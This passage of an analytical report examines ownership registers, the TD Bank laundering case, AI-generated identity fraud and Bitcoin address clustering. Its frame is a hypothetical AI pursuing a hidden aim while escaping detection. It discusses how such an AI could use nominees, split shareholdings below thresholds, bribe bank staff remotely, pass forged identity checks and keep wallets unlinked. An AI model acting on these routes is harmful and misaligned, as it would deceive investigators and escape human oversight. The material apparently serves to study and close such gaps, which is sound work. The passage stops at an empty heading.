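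The Act lets the Treasury exempt a class of companies only if their reports would not serve the public interest and "would not be highly useful" to law enforcement and security agencies. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agreed that American companies' reports met both conditions. But FinCEN's own explanation makes this finding look weak, because FinCEN acknowledged that the exemption could create risks of illicit finance, that it had not yet done the analysis needed to value the lost information, and that its earlier estimates of that value were partly speculative. The states argue that the Treasury has in effect rewritten the law.

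FinCEN kept the requirement for foreign companies because it considers them riskier. It cites the FATF–Egmont study of hidden ownership, in which most cases with a shell company involved a corporation in a foreign jurisdiction. The study is poor support for exempting American companies. Its cases came from many countries, and "foreign" presumably meant foreign to the country investigating, so a Delaware company would count as foreign in a Brazilian investigation.

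Privacy was the main reason for the deletion. Many commenters on the interim rule asked for it, and FinCEN agreed that removing the data would be better for privacy, information security and public trust. Thomson Reuters' *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* says that opponents of the Act also objected to its steep penalties. The public could never search the register, so the privacy concern is about what the government might do with the data and whether someone might steal it. Theft of 15 million reports is a serious worry, and deleting them is the surest protection.

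The courts had not forced the Treasury to give up the register. In December 2025 a federal appeals court held that the Act was within Congress's powers and did not, on its face, violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* reports that the challengers have asked the Supreme Court to review the decision.

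FinCEN expects banks to make up for some of the loss, because they must still ask a company who owns it when it first opens an account. The American Bankers Association objects that banks alone cannot carry the burden of identifying the owners of high-risk companies (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Banks had also hoped to use the register in their own checks (Sanneh, 2026, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*). Each bank sees only its own customers, and no bank asks about the owners of a company that never opens an account.

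State records don't supply the missing ownership information either. GAO found that most states require reports that may name a company's officers or managers, but these people need not be its owners. States also vary in what they collect. GAO recommended that the Treasury identify ways to address the missing information, but the Treasury disagreed.

The register was barely in use, though, so the loss is easy to overstate. GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) reports that only six federal agencies ever received access, and three of them later left the trial. Another 22 agencies were waiting for access in August 2025. Searches by the six fell sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low. FinCEN attributes this to lawsuits, changes to the programme and the exemption, but the fall began two months before the first nationwide court order.

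If the shell companies in the North Korean case against Kejia Wang had reported honestly to such a register, a search for one owner could have found at least three companies that were receiving wages from unrelated employers. But the people behind them were already lying to those employers, and could have lied to the register too, because FinCEN was not checking what companies told it.

### The 2026 evaluation of the United States

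In its evaluation of the United States, published on 1 December 2026, FATF rated the effectiveness of US measures on ownership transparency as Low, the same grade as in 2016 (FATF 2026, quoted in Pycraft). FATF assessed the country as it stood during a visit in March, when the exemption was still interim.

FATF grades a country's rules separately from how well they work. In March 2024, less than three months after reporting began, FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the grade for the US rules on company ownership from non-compliant to largely compliant. The new evaluation lowered it to partially compliant. FATF found that the United States had not shown that the narrower register was proportionate to the risks, and noted that nobody checks the information companies submit. It asked the United States to end the exemption for US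 persons.

The evaluation rated the United States highly or substantially effective on nine of eleven outcomes, which the Treasury emphasised in its announcement. The other Low grade was for the supervision of professions outside finance. Lawyers, accountants and company-formation firms remain outside comprehensive money-laundering rules. The American agents who asked for no documents in the shell-company experiment belong to this group, so neither the agent nor the register will reliably have the owner's name.

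FATF also found that US authorities can identify owners in complex investigations, but cannot search systematically for suspicious companies because the information is scattered and slow to obtain. This would help an AI with a hidden aim, because its plan depends on nobody becoming suspicious. An investigator who already suspected the laboratory company in the invented example could eventually question its director, obtain its bank records and perhaps find out who gives the orders. A searchable register is most useful earlier, for finding connections between companies that nobody suspects yet.

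The United States must now report back to FATF and has three years to act on its main recommendations. It is not on FATF's "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. Bloomberg Law's *OECD Asks US for Progress on Beneficial Ownership Information* (2026) reports that in June the OECD asked the United States for accurate, up-to-date ownership data.

### Identity checks in Britain

Britain has collected the names of companies' "people with significant control" since 2016, and anyone can look up a company's owners for free. The company registry, Companies House, had little power to question the filings it received until the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 allowed it to query and reject them and to require proof of identity.

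Since 18 November 2025, a new director has had to verify their identity before a company can register the appointment, and new owners must do so soon after a company reports them. Existing directors and owners had deadlines spread over the following twelve months, which for most directors depended on when the company had to file its annual confirmation statement. Companies House estimated that 6 to 7 million people would have to verify their identity. Nearly all of them were due to do so by early December 2026, but the timetable doesn't show how many did.

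Applicants can verify their identity online with a photo document and an image of their face, or at a post office. They can also use an authorised agent, such as an accountant or a company formation agent, who must be supervised for compliance with money laundering rules. Everyone who passes receives a personal code to use for every role they hold.

The code makes it much easier for Companies House to link one person's companies. If someone is a director of 300 companies, Companies House can connect them by the code, without having to decide whether "J. Smith" and "John Smith" are the same person. The public does not see the codes. Anyone can search for a director by name on the Companies House website and see their other appointments, but the grouping can miss some. To link an owner's companies, a searcher would need to match names and birth dates in the free bulk data.

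These checks should make it much harder for an AI to register a person it has invented. They show that a named person exists, but not that this person owns the company. In the British case of the two firms run from one London flat, for example, checking the people named on the register would not have revealed the man who appeared to control both firms. The authorised agents are another possible weakness, because agents' standards varied enormously in the shell-company experiment.

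### Closed and linked registers in the European Union

Each EU member state runs its own register. A 2018 directive required them to open these registers to the general public, but on 22 November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck that requirement down in a case from Luxembourg. The court held that public access seriously interfered with owners' rights to privacy and data protection, and was neither strictly necessary nor proportionate. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public within days.

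The court accepted that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data. People who must request access can still check a company they already suspect, but they are less able to browse millions of records for patterns, which is how outsiders often find unexpected connections. Britain is now unusual in allowing such browsing. In ACAMS Today, Knobel notes that only a few of the more than 140 jurisdictions in the Tax Justice Network's secrecy index have public ownership registers.

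*Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard* (2026) reports that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) criticised Italy for blocking access to its national ownership database, even for law enforcement.

A new EU regulation applies from 10 July 2027. It replaces differing national definitions of a beneficial owner with a single one and requires nominee shareholders and directors to disclose whom they act for. An accompanying directive requires the registers to verify what companies submit and sets out who counts as having a legitimate interest. The disclosure rule directly addresses the use of nominees, but it relies on them to report the identity they were hired to conceal.

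EU banks and other regulated firms must also tell the register when its entry differs from what they know about a customer. This adds a second source of information, although a company may have told the same lie to both the firm and the register. *Firms may see leniency on discrepancy reports* (Boffa, 2026) reports that a new EU format for ownership data will not immediately apply to older entries, and that registers may be lenient about discrepancy reports on them. An investigator comparing an old company with a new one may therefore find their records in different formats.

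A system called BORIS connects the national registers, so permitted users can search several of them from one place. Companies have a European identification number, but their owners don't. To find one person's companies in Greece, Bulgaria and Ireland, an investigator would still rely largely on names and birth dates, and the names might be in three alphabets. The invented laboratory project could put one company in each country, and no shared number would link them.

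### How a threshold can leave no owner to report

A percentage threshold can keep every owner off a register even when nobody lies. Suppose a holding company, Alpha, owns 60% of the laboratory company, and five unrelated people own 8% each. Alpha has three owners.

| Owner | Share of Alpha | Share of the laboratory company |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | 40% | 0.40 × 60% = 24% |
| Jonas | 30% | 0.30 × 60% = 18% |
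| Petra | 30% | 0.30 × 60% = 18% |
| Five others | – | 8% each |

Nobody reaches 25%, and although Alpha controls the laboratory company, nobody has a majority of Alpha and so controls the laboratory company through it. There is no owner to report unless one of Alpha's owners has power in some other way, such as through a contract or a right to appoint directors.

In the EU, the laboratory company would name its senior managers instead. The original American rule would have produced much the same names, because it treated senior officers as having substantial control. In Britain, if Alpha is an ordinary British company, the laboratory company reports Alpha, and Alpha's own entry names Mara, Jonas and Petra, who each hold more than 25% of it. If Alpha is a private foreign company, the laboratory company has to report a person behind Alpha only when that person has a majority stake in Alpha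 or otherwise controls it. Nobody does, so the laboratory company can truthfully report that it has no registrable owner.

A threshold of 15% would cover all three of Alpha's owners. The new EU regulation allows the European Commission to set a lower threshold for higher-risk types of company. But lower thresholds require many more honest shareholders to report, and an author can respond by dividing the shares further.

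If all eight people are nominees for one author, that author controls the whole company and must legally be named in any of these systems. But the threshold makes a lie harder to notice, because the filing contains none of the eight names. An investigator cannot use it to see that one of them also appears in another suspicious company, or to choose one to question first.

### Companies without a human owner

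All three systems assume that a human is at the end of the ownership chain. Knobel argues in ACAMS Today that AI could make this assumption obsolete. He describes an artisan who at first sells shoes without a company, then might form one, own it through a second company, hide behind layers of companies and trusts, and finally have an AI design the layers. Each step makes the owner harder to find and ownership registers more valuable, but there is still a person to find. If an AI forms the company for its own purposes, the company may have no human owner.

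The forms provide no way to list an AI as a company's owner. Britain's incorporation form requires the name and address of each initial shareholder, and an AI has no official name or address. The American definition of a beneficial owner includes only natural persons.

If a hired director is hiding a human owner, the company's filing is false, and an investigator who finds the owner can prove it. But when the director is hiding an AI, the law may not require the company to name any other human. Under rules that require a company with no owner to list its senior managers, the director's name could even be the correct entry, and the register would be accurate without showing who makes the decisions.

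Knobel proposes that every company have at least one verified human who is legally liable for it. That person would have to appear before an official body, such as a police station or a bank, when the company is formed and whenever its ownership changes. Countries could also require the person to live there or have a licensed professional confirm that they exist. Knobel would suspend online company formation until fake video can be reliably detected. Requiring a liable human would also deal with an older trick in which two companies own each other and no human owns either.

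This would be a big change for countries that compete on convenience. Knobel notes that it takes under two hours to form a company in Estonia, and EU law requires every member state to allow online formation for at least some companies. He thinks the extra burden would be small if the person lives nearby, but nobody has tested this. The benefit is also uncertain, since Knobel calls the problem science fiction and does not claim that any company is run by an AI alone.

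A nominee would satisfy Knobel's rule. He acknowledges that an AI could remotely hire someone to form a company in person, and says that at least one human would then be involved, "even if only nominally". Investigators would still have someone to question, and if one nominee served 20 companies, a register that identified people reliably would list all 20 together. To avoid that, the AI would need a different nominee for each company.

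Liability might make nominees harder to find, but North Korea's success in hiring laptop hosts suggests that it would not deter everyone. Being asked to sign as a company's liable owner is a clearer warning sign than being asked to plug in a laptop, so fewer people might agree, and those who did might charge more. An AI with money could pay them. Once the company existed, the AI could also secretly pay an existing nominee to follow its instructions. The registered owner would stay the same, so Knobel's second identity check would never take place.

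## Customer checks at banks: the TD Bank case

A company whose registered owner is a nominee still needs a bank account to pay most suppliers. Banks must establish who a customer is before opening an account and monitor how the customer uses it afterwards, and either check could expose the arrangement. A bank that accepts a false or borrowed name may still notice that the transactions don't make sense for that customer. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, failed at both duties for years and pleaded guilty in October 2024. The court and regulatory documents describe in unusual detail how much a bank can know about linked accounts without acting on it.

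### What US banks must do

A person who opens an account must give a name, date of birth, address and identification number, which the bank verifies. When a company opens an account, a rule adopted in 2016 also requires the bank to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company and one person who runs it. The national ownership register now excludes American companies, so the bank has little to check their answers about ownership against.

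Once the account is open, software uses rules called scenarios to screen transactions for patterns such as large cash deposits or money that leaves an account soon after it arrives. A match produces an alert, and an analyst decides whether to investigate. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), a bank must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more within 30 days of detecting them. These include transactions with no apparent lawful purpose and transactions that are unusual for the customer. The bank must also report cash transactions above $10,000 and name the person who carried them out, even if the account belongs to someone else.

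On 13 February 2026, FinCEN stopped requiring banks to identify a company's owners again each time it opens another account, according to DLA Piper's *FinCEN issues exceptive relief from beneficial ownership identification and verification requirements* (2026). The SBA Office of Advocacy notes that banks must still do so if they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier information, or if their own risk procedures require it. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) reports that FinCEN proposed on 17 November to write this relief into the rule itself, with comments due by 19 January 2027. The change makes little difference to an actor with twenty companies, because each company is a new customer and must still name its owners once. But it gives banks one less chance to notice that a company's owner has changed.

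Regulators also want to focus more on "significant or systemic" failures (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026) and less on technical errors. TD Bank's failures would clearly have qualified as significant or systemic.

### Transactions that nobody screened

TD Bank's screening software skipped 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value between January 2018 and April 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank admitted. The skipped transactions were worth about $18.3 trillion, and many of them were low-risk. They included most cheques, all domestic transfers through the network that handles payroll and bills, and transfers between accounts at TD Bank. The internal transfers would have been especially useful for finding links, since a payment between two customers is direct evidence of a connection and TD Bank had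 both sides of the record.

Some scenarios could hardly ever produce an alert. TD Bank screened personal payments through Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, with scenarios designed for wire transfers. An alert required roughly $10,000 to move within five days, but customers could send no more than $10,000 through Zelle in thirty days.

FinCEN also found that faulty links between the bank's accounts and customer identifiers had left about 5.2 million accounts, belonging to more than 2.5 million customers, without a risk score. TD Bank neither admits nor denies FinCEN's findings beyond what it admitted in its guilty plea. Most of these customers had presumably given their real names, so matching them to their accounts was a much easier task than finding a hidden owner.

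Cost was a large part of the reason. Executives expected the compliance budget to stay flat as the bank grew, and managers called new scenarios "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely required.

### Three laundering networks

The Justice Department says three networks moved at least $671 million through the bank, slightly more than the sum of its figures for the individual networks.

| Network | Amount | Identity check | Monitoring |
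|---|---|---|---|
| Sze's cash network, 2018–21 | about $474 million | Could not reveal who controlled the nominees' accounts | Cash reports left out the person making the deposits |
| Jewellery companies, 2021–23 | about $123 million | Revealed that the companies were connected | Produced no alerts on the main account |
| Colombian withdrawals, 2019–22 | over $39 million | Accepted copies of the same passports repeatedly | Analysts saw the pattern, but managers did not act |

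Da Ying Sze, whom staff knew as David, ran the largest network. Nominees set up shell companies and opened accounts for him, and Sze took cash to the counter, sometimes more than $1 million in a day. A surveillance photograph from July 2020 shows an account holder sitting in the background while Sze carries out a $372,000 cash transaction. An accurate cash report would have exposed this arrangement, though checking the account holder's identity would not have. TD Bank's form filled in the account holder's details automatically, and staff filed 564 reports, covering about $413 million, that did not identify Sze as the person making the transaction. If the reports had named him, a search for his name would have linked the accounts, which were held under many different names.

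An AI can't go to a bank counter, so the nearest equivalent would be one device logging in to several customers' accounts. A bank can record that without relying on a teller to fill in a form.

In the jewellery case, the identity check worked. TD Bank knew from the start that at least five shell companies were connected, because they had the same signatories. Yet it filed no suspicious activity report until law enforcement contacted it in April 2022, when the companies had already moved nearly $120 million. The bank had switched off its monitoring scenario for large business cash deposits in about 2011. According to the Justice Department, it would have produced about 161 alerts on the network's main account.

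FinCEN describes what appears to be the same group and adds that another bank had closed the group's accounts after less than a month. TD Bank's investigators also dismissed alerts if the other party's name contained a word such as "jewels", because they assumed one jeweller was paying another. A front company's name can therefore be enough to make an analyst dismiss an alert.

The third network wired money into about 30 TD Bank accounts and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia. Some branches accepted photocopies or screenshots of Venezuelan passports, and the network used the same passports for several accounts. A repeated passport number links accounts only if someone compares the files. In 2019 a team of analysts examined 74 similar accounts and found that some shared an opening date and address. The team recommended looking for more such accounts and for accomplices inside the bank.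 Managers abandoned the proposed changes, partly to avoid inconveniencing customers. Withdrawals in Colombia from all TD Bank accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021.

### Bribed employees and ignored warnings

Five employees took bribes of $50 to $2,500 per account to help the Colombian schemes. One employee opened more than 100 accounts for people who were not present, including one account while the branch was closed. American Banker's *How a TD Bank teller laundered millions for $50 bribes* reports that accomplices emailed names and dates of birth to another employee, who ordered debit cards in those names. Prosecutors called the cardholders "fictitious employees" of shell companies.

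An AI could copy the bribery of bank employees more easily than most methods in the case, because much of the contact took place by email, text message and electronic payment. A bribed employee can make the identity check meaningless, but also links accounts that may have nothing else in common. FinCEN describes one employee who opened more than 2,000 accounts, many of them for shell companies with nominee owners. Grouping suspicious accounts by the employee who opened them could have exposed this person, but TD Bank did not identify the five insiders until law enforcement arrested one of them in October 2023.

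Other employees had raised concerns. One asked in February 2021 how Sze's purchases of bank cheques could not be money laundering, and a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is." A branch manager warned superiors that tellers were uncomfortable handling the transactions. The understaffed team that received internal reports told several branches to stop reporting customers already under review, and some employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the activity. Regular summaries also highlighted companies in Sze's network, but the only executive who received them did not read them carefully.

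Willkie (2026) reports that an assistant store manager processed about $92 million in bank cheques for the network, despite knowing that TD Bank had closed several of Sze's accounts for suspicious activity. The bank dealt with the accounts one at a time while Sze kept using others. After law enforcement told the bank that Sze was making the deposits, the bank took almost two years to correct any of its suspicious activity reports. Closing an account took nearly four months on average, and in that time customers the bank had already decided to drop moved another $5.16 billion.

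TD Bank became the first American bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The bank owed about $3.1 billion, less than the nearly $3.8 billion in penalties listed by the ABA Banking Journal, because some payments counted towards more than one penalty. Its main regulator, the OCC (2024), also restricted its growth.

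A well-run bank would probably have stopped all three networks much sooner, so the case is weak evidence of how an AI would fare at one. But offenders can choose their bank, and as with formation agents, those who can keep applying need to find only one weak firm. Sze had tried many banks and found TD Bank by far the most permissive. TD Bank's managers acknowledged in 2019 that the Colombian launderers were coming to them because other banks had stricter controls.

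### Forged and AI-generated identities

None of these networks needed a convincing forgery, because branches accepted photocopies and employees who took bribes skipped the checks. An online application depends more on the evidence the applicant submits, because software compares the photographed document with the applicant's face and checks the document for signs of tampering.

In November 2024, FinCEN warned banks about identity documents, photographs and videos made with generative AI. Banks had been reporting more suspected fakes since 2023, and some offenders had used fakes to open accounts, through which they laundered the proceeds of fraud. The warning shows that fakes can pass a bank's identity checks, but not how often they do, because banks can report only the fakes they notice.

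*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested detection software on real and fake media that had circulated online in 2024. Freely available detectors did far worse on these than on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. The results suggest that a detector's score on older fakes is a poor guide to how well it will detect new ones. They don't show how likely a fake is to deceive a bank, because a bank can control how an applicant takes the picture and compare it with other information.

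Making the checks stricter would turn away more honest customers. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial identity-checking systems on 3,991 people. One system that performed evenly across demographic groups rejected about 10.5% of genuine applicants.

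Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forged application passes a bank's check 5% of the time. Someone applying to 59 similar banks would have a 95% chance of opening at least one account. If every bank added a second, independent check that forgeries also passed 5% of the time, the applicant would need to try almost 1,200 banks for the same chance. But if each check also rejected 10% of honest customers, the two together would reject 19%. In practice, the second check would probably add less protection than this, because someone who can forge a good passport photograph can probably also produce a matching face.

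### Checks that don't depend on a true name

Banks can therefore combine the document and the face with other evidence. In its alert, FinCEN advised banks to look for device or location data that did not match the applicant's documents, and said that banks often found fakes by reviewing an application a second time. A bank can also use device records to link failed applications it has received, but linking applications made to different banks requires those banks to share records.

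Monitoring can work even when a customer's name is false. FinCEN describes a group of TD Bank customers who estimated their annual sales at no more than $1 million and then moved over $1 billion in about nine months. A supposed heating and air-conditioning company reported annual sales of at most $500,000 but had more than $3.5 million in suspicious transactions over a similar period. The bank could have noticed either mismatch without knowing who the customers really were.

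A bank that notices a mismatch can ask the customer to explain it. In September 2026, US regulators confirmed that banks may ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money, as long as they do not reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report. Asking may work less well against an AI, which could quickly produce a plausible explanation and matching invoices. The bank would learn more by contacting the supplier named on an invoice.

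The invented laboratory company would be much harder to catch through monitoring than these customers were. It could truthfully tell the bank that it expected to buy modest amounts of laboratory supplies, and its purchases would match. Launderers attract attention because they need to move a lot of money quickly, while a small project might need only a few thousand dollars. The deposit that funded the company might be the most revealing entry on its statement. If that money came from a cryptocurrency exchange, the bank might see the exchange's name but not the wallet behind the payment.

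## Cryptocurrency wallets and how they are traced to one holder

The wallet behind that payment could belong to anyone, because nobody has to approve a new one. A Bitcoin address is roughly an account number. To create one, a program picks a very large random number, called the private key, and computes the address from it, which takes a fraction of a second and works offline. Whoever has the key can spend what the address holds. *Shedding Light on Complex Bitcoin Mixer Transactions* (2026) notes that users can create as many addresses as they like, so long as they keep the keys. A wallet is the software that stores the keys, and one wallet can manage thousands of addresses. For an AI, an address is the easiest identity to obtain, since it requires no nominee, forged passport or CAPTCHA.

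The payments, however, are public. No bank keeps Bitcoin's accounts, so thousands of computers each hold a copy of the whole ledger, the blockchain, and check every new payment against it. The ledger shows the amount, the time and the addresses on both sides, and nobody can delete an entry. An investigator can download all of it without a court order. Someone who learns in 2030 who held an address in 2026 can still look up what that person paid and received through it. Pfitzmann and Hansen's assumption that the observer forgets nothing is true here.

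### Two rules for grouping addresses

Bitcoin records a holder's money as separate amounts created by past payments, not as a running balance. A holder who wants to spend one of these amounts has to spend all of it, as with a banknote. If the amount is larger than the payment, the wallet sends the rest back to its owner as change, often to a new address.

Suppose the AI in the laboratory example has received 0.03 bitcoin at address A1 and 0.05 at address A2, and owes the contractor 0.07. Neither amount is enough alone, so the wallet combines them.

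| Goes in | Comes out |
|---|---|
| 0.0300 from A1 | 0.0700 to C, which has received payments before |
| 0.0500 from A2 | 0.0099 to A3, which has never appeared before |
| | 0.0001 as a fee to the network |

The ledger doesn't say who holds any of these addresses, but an investigator can apply two rules.

1. Addresses spent together probably share a holder. Spending from A1 and A2 takes both private keys, and people rarely share those, so A1 and A2 go into one group, or cluster.
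2. A fresh address that receives the remainder probably belongs to the payer. C has a history and A3 has none, so A3 is more likely to be the change, and joins the cluster.

If the wallet later spends A3's 0.0099 bitcoin together with money at a fourth address, A4, the first rule adds A4 to the cluster. If A4 got its money from an exchange, a business that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money, that exchange may know whose account it came from. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (Harrigan and Fretter, 2016) offers reasons why such simple rules work so well in practice, including that people reuse addresses and that wallets combine amounts when they don't need to.

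Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues (2013) made the method famous in *A Fistful of Bitcoins*. To identify the holders of some addresses, they made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services, and noted which addresses those services used. This and similar work gave them 1,070 labelled addresses. A label on one address applies to every other address in its cluster, so after clustering, the labels covered about 1.8 million of the roughly 12 million addresses then in existence.

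Their change rule was stricter than the one above. It treated an address as the change address only if it was new, every other receiving address had appeared before, and the payer had not openly sent change to one of the paying addresses. They could not check the results with the holders, so they counted the rule as wrong if the change address later received another payment, since wallets normally used a change address only once. The first version was wrong about 13% of the time by this measure, and successive refinements brought that down to 0.17%. Even so, the rule at one stage grouped 1.6 million addresses together, including those of a large exchange, a payment processor and the drug market Silk Road, which had different owners.

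### One wrong merge

That giant cluster came from the same weakness as chaining in ordinary record matching, where one false link joins two whole groups. Suppose the AI pays the contractor, who uses a new address for every invoice, and the AI's wallet sends its change to an old address. The second rule then wrongly labels the contractor's new address as the AI's change address and groups the contractor and the AI as one person. Every other client who paid into the contractor's cluster then appears to have paid the AI.

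Wrongly merging two clusters of addresses does more damage when the clusters are larger. Suppose two correct clusters have 1,000 and 2,000 addresses. Together they contain about 2.5 million pairs of addresses that really share a holder. Merging them adds 2 million false pairs, so precision, the share of grouped pairs that really share a holder, falls from 100% to about 56%.

Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, noted that researchers had no known answers against which to test the change rules, so they built a set from the ledger. Sometimes a holder later spends the change together with money from one of the original paying addresses, and the first rule then reveals which amount was the change. They used tens of millions of such payments to score each version of the change rule, and trained a program to combine the versions and reject low-confidence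 merges. Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis (2026), in *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks*, report 99.43% accuracy for a rerun of that program. At that rate, about 5,700 decisions in every million are wrong, and any of them might join two strangers. The known answers also come entirely from holders whose later spending revealed their change, so they are weak evidence about holders who never revealed it.

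*How to Peel a Million* (Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues, 2022) examines patterns across a whole cluster of addresses instead of single payments. Its data included 120 clusters checked by Chainalysis, the largest company that sells blockchain tracing, which identified 60 as correct and 60 as merging different holders. The paper focuses mainly on peel chains, in which a holder pays small sums out of a large one and the remainder moves to a new address each time. If a cluster's earlier payments all share the same technical features, the next payment in the chain probably has them too, so the method uses those features to follow the chain. It made far fewer false links than older rules for identifying the address that receives the remainder. The method depends on the holder behaving consistently, which an AI running standard wallet software would do unless it took care not to.

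Schnoering and colleagues try to repair clusters after they have been built. Their program learns to place addresses near each other if they have similar positions in the flow of payments. It then rebuilds each cluster from the closest addresses outwards and flags any merge across a large gap, so an investigator can split the cluster there. But the program learns from clusters that the usual rules produced, so it may also learn some of their mistakes. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) describes a stricter method called KeyLinker, which links addresses only if they derive from the same public key. KeyLinker makes no false merges, but it finds nothing if the holder uses a new key for each address.

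### Tests against known answers

*Cryptocurrency Network Analysis* (2025), a survey, says that research has consistently shown the rule that addresses spent together belong to one holder to be reliable. The newest test, *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* by Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026), gives the rule much weaker support. It used lists of addresses that European cryptocurrency businesses had to report by law. Among the reported addresses alone, the rule never merged two businesses, and it found 71% of the pairs of addresses that belonged to the same business. Most of those pairs came from a single large business, and for some others the rule failed almost completely.

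Precision fell to 0.36 and recall to 0.44 when Müller and colleagues examined whole clusters, including addresses nobody had reported. The rule often found only some of a business's addresses, or merged them into a larger cluster. Some of the unreported addresses might belong to the business, which would make 0.36 too low, but a prosecutor who seizes everything in a cluster cannot assume they do. Müller and colleagues conclude that courts should consider how much the rule's reliability varies between businesses and with how it is measured.

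Commercial tracing seems to make the opposite mistake and miss addresses that belong to the same holder. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared Chainalysis's labels with records that police had seized from three illegal services. False positives stayed below 0.5%, but the share of addresses that Chainalysis had identified ranged from 24.54% to 94.85%. Thomson Reuters puts the share at about 25% for BestMixer, a service for disguising payments, and at 79% and 95% for two drug markets, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. The tool therefore did worst where the operator was trying hardest to hide payments. Chainalysis adds its own rules and intelligence to the basic tracing rules and appears to leave out links it is unsure of, which would explain why its errors differ so much from those Müller and colleagues found.

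All of these tests concern businesses with many customers. An AI's project might use a few dozen addresses, which would give the rules less data and tracing companies less reason to look. The AI could also try to keep each identity's money separate. In the example, though, it combined A1 and A2 because neither held enough, and it would face the same problem whenever no single balance covered a bill.

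### Ledgers that work like bank accounts

Neither rule works on Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, because Ethereum keeps a running balance for each account. Each payment comes from a single account, so it doesn't combine funds from several accounts, and no change returns to the sender.

On Ethereum, investigators look at who first funded an account. Every payment carries a fee in Ethereum's own currency, so a new account can't do anything until another account sends it some, and that account may belong to the same holder. Deposit addresses at exchanges are a stronger clue. Many exchanges give each customer a personal one, and if two accounts that seem unconnected both pay into it, the same customer probably controls both. Victor (2020), in *Address Clustering Heuristics for Ethereum*, used mainly this clue to group 17.9% of the active accounts and found more than 340,000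 holders who probably had several. The other accounts may well have belonged to people with only one, so the method did not necessarily miss the remaining 82%.

Money also moves between ledgers. *A Survey of Transaction Tracing Techniques for Blockchain Systems* (2025) describes the rapid growth of services that swap one token for another without taking custody of either. When a swap moves money to another ledger, the investigator has to find a payment there that roughly matches it in value and time.

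### From a cluster to a name: the Bitcoin Fog case

A cluster shows that certain addresses share a holder but doesn't identify the holder. The name usually comes from an exchange. If any address in the cluster has received money from an exchange account or paid into one, the police can ask the exchange for the customer's documents, and the name then applies to the whole cluster.

Roman Sterlingov's prosecution tested this reasoning in an American court. Bitcoin Fog was a mixer, a service that pools its customers' coins and pays each customer back with coins from others. In 2024 a jury found that Sterlingov, a Swedish citizen, had run it, and a judge sentenced him to 12.5 years in prison. The government's figures for how much money Bitcoin Fog handled have varied. L33tz and Baydakova's *Sterlingov Appeal* gives a total of close to $336 million, including $78 million related to drug markets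 and similar sites. After the verdict, the Department of Justice put the total at about $400 million and said that most of it came from such markets.

The prosecution used Chainalysis's Reactor software to work out which addresses belonged to Bitcoin Fog. The defence called it "junk science" and asked the court to exclude it, because nobody had peer-reviewed all of its methods and it had no known error rate. The trial judge accepted that some of the methods had not been peer-reviewed and that Chainalysis kept no central record of errors, but found substantial evidence that the software was highly reliable and, if anything, conservative. The judge also pointed out that the defence could have traced the payments itself on the public ledger. Results published the following year by Lubbertsen and colleagues fit well with the judge's view that the software was conservative, but they do not include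 an error rate for Bitcoin Fog, which was not one of the three services studied.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Sterlingov could personally see how the clustering worked. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes the court's view that each such disclosure raises the stakes in a "cat-and-mouse game" between detection and evasion. That concern puts a defendant in an awkward position, because he has to challenge a method whose details the government would prefer to keep from him.

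Clustering identified the mixer, Bitcoin Fog, but prosecutors relied mostly on ordinary records to connect it to Sterlingov. A Mt. Gox exchange account in his name had sent 36 bitcoin to an outside wallet, and investigators followed the money through several steps to Bitcoin Fog. Someone had also logged in to his account at Liberty Reserve, a defunct payment service, and to accounts linked to Bitcoin Fog from the same internet address, once only a minute apart. The defence argued that the address probably belonged to a VPN, which many unconnected people can use at once.

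At the appeal hearing in May 2026, one judge was troubled that the government's expert had called a shared user "likely" without saying how often strangers' log-ins overlap in this way, a rate known in record matching as u. "There's just no framework for a likely conclusion," the judge said. An overlap that happens by chance once in a thousand comparisons can multiply the odds of a shared user by up to 1,000, while one that happens once in ten can multiply them by at most 10.

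The court nevertheless upheld the conviction on 25 September 2026. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, it found the forensic evidence linking Sterlingov to the mixer sufficiently reliable. The ruling concerns whether a jury may hear the evidence and doesn't establish how often such evidence is wrong. Sterlingov maintains that he was only a customer.

Sterlingov's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, told L33tz and Baydakova that investigators settled on his client because they could find no other name, and that they had his only because he identified himself to Mt. Gox in 2011 when he did not have to. If an AI used an exchange, the account would be in the name of a nominee or an invented person, and the trail would stop there, at least for a while. The investigator would still know that one party held every wallet in the cluster, and that may damage a hidden project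 more than a name would.

### Mixing, privacy coins and the law

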